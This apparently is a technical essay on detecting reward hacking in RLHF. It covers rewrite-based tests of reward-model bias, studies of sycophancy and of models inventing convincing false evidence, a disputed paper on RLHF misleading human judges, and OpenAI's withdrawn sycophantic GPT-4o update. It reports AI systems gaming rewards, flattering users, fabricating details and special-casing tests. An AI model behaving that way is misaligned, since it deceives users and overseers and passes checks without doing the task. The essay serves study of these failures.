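High-scoring biographies may be full of exact dates because dates raise the reward, or because well-researched biographies contain many of them. Reading the top answers can't show which. Three tests can help, and the ones that take more work are more convincing. The easiest is to compare the scores of answers to the same prompt with and without the pattern. A stronger test is to edit the pattern into or out of an answer and score it again. The strongest is to retrain the policy without the suspected reward.

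### Comparing answers to the same prompt

This test needs only saved rollouts. For each prompt that has answers both with and without the pattern, you subtract the mean score of the answers without it from the mean score of those with it, then average the differences over prompts. This controls for the topic but not for any other difference between the answers. The 76.2% figure in OpenAI's goblin audit came from a comparison like this, so it couldn't show whether goblins or playfulness raised the scores.

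The comparison also becomes less reliable as a pattern spreads. If 15 of 16 answers open with a compliment, the result depends on the one that doesn't, and that answer may be unusual in other ways.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a more controlled version, for a reward model suspected of favouring the word "AI". GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers with similar content to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the word and one without. The reward model's average score was 5.84 for the "AI" answers and 5.23 for the others, and it scored the "AI" answer higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four outside reward models scored the "AI" answers lower on average. If those answers had simply been better, the outside models should have scored them higher too. Checking against other reward models takes little effort, but it won't reveal a bias that most of them share.

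### Editing an answer and scoring it again

In an invented example, a policy answers how-to questions, and its highest-scoring answers tend to number their steps. Answers with numbered steps average 6 points, and answers to the same prompts without them average 3. Removing the step numbers from the first group, while keeping every instruction, lowers its average to 5.8. Adding step numbers to the second group raises its average to 3.2.

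So the numbering itself accounts for only 0.2 of the 3-point raw difference. The other 2.8 points come from whatever accompanies it. Perhaps the policy numbers its steps when it can give the whole procedure and writes a vague paragraph when it can't. A penalty on numbered steps would then fall mostly on the more complete answers.

An effect of 0.2 points can still matter. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of numbering by e², or about 7. *DynaCF* (2026) instead measures how often a reward model changes its preference between two answers when the preferred one is stripped of its surface style. Removing the numbering from an answer that leads by 3 points doesn't change the preference, but among answers of nearly equal quality, 0.2 points may decide which one training reinforces.

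The test also needs to check that the reward changes when it should, because a reward model that ignores numbering might ignore everything else too. For mathematics, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) replaces a correct final answer with a wrong one, and a wrong one with the correct one, without changing the rest of the solution. The reward should fall in the first case and rise in the second.

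### Why one rewrite isn't enough

Usually a language model does the editing, and it changes more than it should. Suppose that in the numbering example it also tidies the grammar of every answer it touches, which adds 0.5 points. The averages then look like this:

| | Original | After one rewrite | After a second rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers that began with numbers | 6.0 (numbers) | 6.3 (no numbers) | 6.5 (numbers) |
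| Answers that began without | 3.0 (no numbers) | 3.7 (numbers) | 3.5 (no numbers) |

The last two columns both contain text with tidied grammar, so the difference between them is the correct 0.2 in each row. Comparing the original with only one rewrite gives contradictory results, because removing the numbers seems to raise the score by 0.3 and adding them seems to raise it by 0.7.

This correction comes from Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Write r for the reward, x for the prompt and y for the original answer. If y lacks the pattern, the estimated effect is

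r(x, add(y)) − r(x, remove(add(y))),

and if y already has it, the estimate is

r(x, add(remove(y))) − r(x, remove(y)).

Averaging each formula over many answers gives two effects, which can differ. The first is more useful for predicting whether a habit will spread, since it measures how much adding the habit to an answer without it would raise the reward.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to start differently. One review full of typos scored −7.6. The rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6, but GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so the 2-point difference didn't isolate the effect of the vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Across the dataset, the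 raw comparison and the single rewrite became more misleading as the researchers added typos, while the double rewrite kept giving an effect near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that the method works assumes that rewriting has the same side effects whether it adds or removes the pattern, and that these side effects add to the score independently of the pattern. Grammar corrections probably meet the first condition, but changes in length may not, because a model can add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one. Someone still has to read a sample of the pairs, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is subjective.

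On several leading reward models, the raw comparison showed much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. That seems too strong, given how much longer policies' answers became in the 2023 experiments. Reber and colleagues did not train policies, and they say it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity would carry over to a policy.

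### Where reward models and readers disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with human readers. They tested five features, with 100 questions each: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to reduce the feature. Four reward models scored the two rewritten versions, and three people chose between them. The last column below is calculated from the paper's agreement scores, which leave out ties and three-way splits.

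| Feature | Reward models preferred the exaggerated version | Readers preferred it | All three readers agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 42% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than readers | about 50% | 22% |

The reward models disagreed with the majority of readers on 39.4% of pairs overall, partly because the readers' votes were noisy. On length and sycophancy, all three readers agreed no more often than they would by chance, which is a quarter of the time. On sycophancy, the reward models and readers favoured the flattering version at similar rates but disagreed on about 41% of individual pairs, which could happen even if both were choosing nearly at random. The average rates are more trustworthy, and they differ widely between reward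 models and readers for length, jargon and vagueness.

The edits didn't always change only the intended attribute. In the printed example for length, "improves cardiovascular health" becomes "may experience enhanced cardiovascular system functionality", so the long version also has more jargon. Rewriting that version to be shorter might not remove the jargon.

When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time. These models are no longer current, but the result is a reason not to use a language model to decide whether flattery improves an answer.

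Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the comparisons that had trained the reward models. When only one answer had a list, labellers had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the worse answer had the unwanted feature. The reward models' disagreement with readers fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose slightly, since the original reward models hadn't favoured those features more than readers did.

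In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model without listing the unwanted features. They ask a language model what should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy or relevance, and make pairs of answers that differ in one of these. They also attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them as tied. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model learns to ignore the remaining differences in style. The method improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%, and also improved best-of-n selection.

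### Most guesses fail

He, Wu and colleagues (*RewardExplainer*, 2026) measured how often plausible explanations hold up when the answers are edited. GPT-4o read a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt and proposed features that the reward model might have favoured. Another model then added each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if adding the feature raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.

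Only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, about 25% would pass. Some failures may come from poor rewrites, since He and colleagues compare each original with only one rewrite. Requiring both edits to work does guard against a rewriter that improves everything, because removing the feature would then raise the score too. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. People may guess better than GPT-4o, but a reader who finds a convincing pattern in the top answers should still expect it to fail these tests fairly often.

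The search can also find patterns that few people would think to test. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose features more common in high-scoring answers, test them by rewriting answers, and vary the promising ones. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the reward and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the answer without it. Three models from different companies did the final rewrites, so that the result wouldn't depend on one model's quirks. Of 17 candidates, 10 were confirmed on new prompts.

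Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often scored answers higher when they had three spaces between words. The search found this by chance, after a typo in one sampled answer led it to test other typographical features. A more serious bias appeared on questions about invented events. Adding specific false details raised the reward by 2.5 points, which corresponds to a preference of more than 90% under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Training a model on a reward with this bias would encourage it to make up details, such as dates in biographies.

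### Retraining without the suspected reward

Rescoring shows how a reward model scores a given set of answers. To find out whether the reward caused the policy's pattern, a developer has to train the policy again with that reward removed and everything else unchanged. In the LeetCode experiment, which made a similar comparison, the policy trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so the loophole was the cause.

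OpenAI's goblin fix was not a clean test of this kind. The company attributes the drop in GPT-5.4's goblin mentions to retiring the Nerdy personality, not to retraining. For later training it both removed the reward and filtered the data, so a decline in a later model couldn't be credited to removing the reward alone. Even a clean test wouldn't have shown whether the reward favoured goblins specifically or playfulness in general, because removing it would have reduced the goblins in either case. A thorough investigation therefore needs both retraining, to identify which reward caused a habit, and editing, to identify what that reward favours.

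Checking a correction also requires retraining. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the policy to another bias or makes it worse, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. This is because the policy will go on to write answers that the set doesn't represent. They recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

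If retraining costs too much, best-of-n selection is a partial substitute. A developer can sample, say, 64 answers to each prompt, select the highest-scoring answer under the old reward and under the corrected one, and compare how often the habit appears in the two sets of selected answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that its corrected rewards reduced unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy both in best-of-n selection and in GRPO training.

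### When is a rewarded habit a hack?

Passing all these tests shows that the reward favours a pattern, but the pattern may deserve it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore judge a reward model by whether it prefers the exaggerated version of a response, such as one with more lists or jargon, about as often as readers do.

The reward for a pattern can also depend on the type of prompt. Wang and colleagues found that on a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B rewarded only one of seven formatting features, bold text, but on how-to questions it also strongly rewarded lists. Rewarding lists there may be appropriate, since steps are easier to follow in a list.

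Caveats are similar. He and colleagues include "credibility through quantified uncertainty" among six potential hacks. In their example, a user says that a model's expected accuracy is about 70%, with about 2 percentage points of variation between runs, and asks what to expect. The original answer says "around 70%". The edited answer adds that this is "roughly 80–90%" certain, a figure with no basis in the question. But an answer that mentioned the 2-point variation would have been better than either.

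These standards apply to one pair of answers at a time, so they can miss a pattern that is a problem only when repeated. Readers preferred the structured version of an answer nearly nine times in ten, about as often as the reward models did. A policy that put lists in almost every answer would therefore pass, though anyone who used it for a week might find it tiresome. The standards could also miss the goblin mentions, because no single one was worth objecting to.

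The judgement has to cover a set of answers, and the standard has to be fixed before anyone counts. For instance, readers could mark which of 100 varied prompts would benefit from a numbered list, without seeing any answers. Suppose they mark 30, the reference model uses lists on 35, and the policy uses them on 85. At least 55 of the policy's lists are unnecessary by the readers' own standard. If editing also shows that lists raise the reward on those prompts, it is reasonable to call the habit a reward hack. If lists don't affect the reward, the habit is still a fault, but something else causes it.

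The choice of readers affects the result. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, paid participants judged four of the features, but the vagueness questions concerned research on language processing, so three of the authors judged those. Specialists can tell whether a technical sentence makes a real claim or just mentions a topic, which laypeople often can't. The three authors were unanimous more often than the paid participants were on any other feature. But they knew what the study was testing, so their agreement may partly reflect shared expectations.

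A team can reduce that problem by mixing the policy's and the reference model's answers and hiding which is which. The team can also ask a narrow question, such as whether an answer needed a list, and have several people judge the same answers. If the judges disagree on 20 of 100 prompts, a gap of 55 unnecessary lists between the two models is still convincing, but a gap of 10 isn't.

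## What did reading catch that reward curves, win rates and user tests missed?

Many of the habits described so far spread while the reward was rising, and in some cases labellers or users also preferred the new model. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score. These measures can miss a bad habit for different reasons, and whether reading samples would have helped depends on the reason.

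### Faults that disappear in an average

A reward curve shows the mean over all answers, so a rare trick like the one in the first section's invented example barely changes it. User tests are also poor at detecting rare tricks, which is why they missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing.

An average over several qualities can also make a large fault look small. When Baldo and colleagues trained a counselling policy on the reward model alone, its score on the outside benchmark fell by 0.30 points on a six-point scale. The benchmark averages five ratings, and they fell by very different amounts:

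| Rating | Best checkpoint | Late in training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | −0.12 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | −0.15 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | −0.23 |
| Relationship with the patient | 3.76 | 3.51 | −0.25 |
| Communication faults specific to AI | 3.29 | 2.52 | −0.77 |
| Overall | 3.69 | 3.39 | −0.30 |

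Half of the total decline comes from the communication rating. This benchmark showed the hacking, and the breakdown suggests where to look, but neither identifies the habits. Identifying them required a language model to read rollouts and describe what it found. By the end of training, more than 90% of the policy's replies had at least one of the 20 habits on the resulting list, and the average reply had more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start.

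The language-model reader wasn't especially quick to catch hacks, though. In the run with penalties, replies that opened with "Okay" spread just as they had in the run without penalties, until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered the habit.

### Evaluators with the same preferences as the training judge

Another model or a group of people can check whether a rising reward reflects better answers, but only if they don't share the bias that training exploited. In CHERRL, a policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs. A policy trained without the planted bias scored 8.5, even though it was much better at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same features as their biased judge. They didn't test this, and a gap of two points could be noise.

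Human labellers can have the same bias as the reward model. In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation work, the labellers' preference for copied sentences raised both the reward and the win rates, and only readers with different priorities recognised the problem.

Reading high-reward samples helps only if a careful reader can see the fault. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make faults harder for people to see. If they are right, people who read high-scoring answers will notice compliments but miss well-argued falsehoods.

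### The claim that training misleads readers

Wen and colleagues distinguish an answer's correctness from the approval of a person with limited time, and both from the training reward, which imitates that approval. If people and the reward share a weakness, such as giving high ratings to any argument with statistics in it, training may raise human approval without making the answers more accurate.

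They tested this on two tasks. In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The researchers trained one version with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a task-specific reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments.

In the second task, a coding model of similar size wrote programs and earned a reward for each program that passed the problem's two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so this reward reasonably approximated how they checked code.

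Thirty-five people hired online then judged the answers about passages, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written what they were reading. Correctness barely changed with training, but the judgements did:

| | Passages, general reward model | Passages, task-specific reward model | Programs |
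| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People judging the policy trained with the task-specific reward model did worse than chance, which was 50% because each passage had only two options.

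The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The original model also invented evidence, but the trained policies did so more convincingly and contradicted themselves less often in their arguments. The trained coding model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. The students evaluating these programs found them hard to follow and relied on their own tests, which some wrong programs passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

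Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may not reveal such faults, because developers, like other people, may wrongly believe that the model has improved. However, their experiment tested hurried reading. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The dataset's correct answers come from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so patient readers could evidently tell right answers from wrong ones, at least when they weren't shown a persuasive argument for the wrong option.

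### What the reward model couldn't see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes that this was ordinary training. The three had planned to build on the work and began by reproducing part of it without human evaluators. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell. Then they noticed that each of their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of answers. Wen and colleagues hadn't known that the starting model they released already chose B 88.5% of the time.

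This prompted Chandna and colleagues to examine the training code. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that about 87% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument without any of the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

In a repeat of the experiment, both models saw the full passage, Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, replaced Llama 2, and the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

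The missing text explains only part of the reward hacking that Chandna and colleagues reproduced, although they conclude that it explains all of it. In a control run, they shortened the inputs again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the combination of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to be accurate, but the older model or the original prompts must have contributed to the decline in accuracy.

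The replicators reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

The version that Chandna and colleagues posted online in December 2025 includes a reply from researchers who wrote the original paper. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies may lack the computing power to train on long ones. Because they never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, they stand by their claim that the deception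 was unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, since labellers often judge answers they can't check. It is less convincing about the policy, because imitating a hurried judge doesn't require hiding the passage from the model that answers. The paper also called its set-up standard without mentioning either choice. The human results are still good evidence that plausible wrong answers can fool hurried readers, but weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

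Reading the reward model's inputs would have exposed the problem within minutes, because anyone who tried to score the arguments themselves would have found it impossible without the passage. Reading the policy's prompts would have been nearly as informative, because most of the passages ended before the relevant part. Reading only the high-scoring arguments might not have raised suspicion, since an invented quotation looks real to a reader without the passage.

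Readers should therefore see the prompt exactly as the policy received it and the input exactly as the scorer received it. This would also help them notice when a length cap cuts off the end of the scorer's input, as it did with the padded text in the video-search case.

### Faults that nobody was measuring

Evaluations reveal only the faults that someone thought to measure. Accuracy scores didn't show that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages, and OpenAI says that no drop in evaluation scores or unusual training metric alerted it to ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

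OpenAI had already had a more serious failure of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, which it released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one update. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought users' ratings probably made the problem worse,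 because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Testing reward changes separately can miss a hack that appears only when they are combined. In an invented example, the main reward takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer, and two new changes each add 0.3. With either change alone, flattery still loses 0.2 points, and with β = 0.1 the optimal policy would cut its odds to about a seventh. With both changes, flattery gains 0.1 points and its odds rise by a factor of 2.7.

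### Why OpenAI launched the update

Before launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It then A/B tested the model with a small number of users and examined their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and use of the product. The evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the model.

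Experts at OpenAI also talked with the model, a practice the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Colleagues had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and OpenAI had research projects on mirroring and emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy.

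The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague sense that something was wrong. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

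### When approval is what the policy exploits

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because thumbs-up ratings were part of both the training reward and the test, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on both. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and that the policy over-optimised it. OpenAI's account fits this but doesn't confirm that such a reward model existed.

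Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT's users do both. Someone who has written an angry message about a colleague may be pleased to be told the anger is justified, while a labeller with no stake in the quarrel can judge the advice.

Lambert also suggests that the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. The A/B result would then have been correct as an average. For example, if the new model won 52% of comparisons in 97% of conversations and only 30% in the remaining 3%, its overall win rate would still be 51.3%. Even the 30% figure assumes that people asking for personal advice would immediately recognise flattery as bad advice, which is unlikely.

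Delayed measures of satisfaction are harder to exploit than immediate approval, because a user may approve of an edit at first and remove it an hour later. In an A/B test of Composer, Jackson and colleagues measured how often the model's edits stayed in the user's code and how often users sent a dissatisfied follow-up. But these measures can also mislead, because users will keep most of a model's edits if it makes only safe ones.

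### What the testers' unease was worth

The GPT-4o episode is evidence for human inspection, but not for reading high-reward samples in particular. The testers talked with a candidate model and did not read the rollouts that had scored highest in training. They also didn't name the fault.

It was also hard to know how much weight to give the testers' unease. Lambert notes that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. If testers feel uneasy about most new models, their unease about any one of them is weak evidence of a problem. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt this way before a launch that went well.

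The team could have tested the feeling by giving the old and new models the same 100 messages, each from a user describing a bad plan, and counting how many plans each model endorsed. If the old model endorsed 20 and the new one 40, the difference would be about three standard errors. To find out what to count, the team could have read answers that scored much higher on the thumbs-up reward than on the main reward. Flattery would probably have been common among them.

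In response, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase to get direct feedback from interested users. It also promised to announce subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

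These changes didn't prevent the goblins, which OpenAI began to count only after users complained about GPT-5.1. Qualitative evidence can block a launch only if somebody notices the fault beforehand.

### What counts and benchmarks caught

Reading also misses problems, and counting has sometimes revealed them. Wen and colleagues' study involved 150 hours of human evaluation, but they didn't know that their starting model chose B nearly nine times in ten. Their evaluators judged one answer at a time, and a single B looks normal. Chandna and colleagues found the pattern by tallying the letters.

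Composer's clarifying questions also looked sensible one at a time, and Cursor caught that habit by monitoring how often the model made edits.

Reading is also a poor way to detect factual errors. Many readers would have liked the short, confident answers that Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty produced, or the biographies full of exact but often false dates. Reading more closely won't reveal the errors unless the reader looks up the facts.

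Finally, somebody who reads only the top of the ranking misses faults at the bottom, such as the ever longer wrong answers under GRPO.

### Which signal came first

The table lists the cases in which the developers' or researchers' accounts make the order of events reasonably clear.

| Fault | First recorded sign | What identified the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit text after a flipped reward sign | Researchers saw the output when training had finished | The same output |
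| Over-optimised Reddit summaries | Labellers preferred them less often | Reading the summaries |
| Praise for the question and the answer | Unusually high rewards | Reading those rollouts |
| Empty answers that a judge accepted | Shrinking answers and rising KL divergence | Reading the answers |
| Special-casing by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Classifiers flagged training transcripts | The same transcripts |
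| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Testers felt that something was off | Use by the public after launch |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Users' complaints and one researcher's observation | Word counts, then a comparison of rewards |
| Composer's avoidance of risky edits | A falling share of responses with edits | Not reported |
| The same letter in nearly every answer | A tally of the letters | Reading the training code |

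In five of the nine cases, the first sign of a problem was a number, and in four of those someone then had to read answers or code to find out what was wrong. None of the five numbers was a steadily rising reward. The closest was in the praise case, where the researchers looked at individual rollouts with unusually high rewards, not at the average.

Faults tended to show up first in the metrics when they changed something easy to count, such as length, edits or letters. When the metrics looked normal or good, people or classifiers found the faults first. This pattern may partly reflect what gets published, since unnoticed habits don't appear in papers.

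In the other four cases, no metric on record showed the problem before people or classifiers noticed it. A team that waited for a metric to show a problem before reading samples, as Verma's troubleshooting chart suggests, would have had no reason to start reading.
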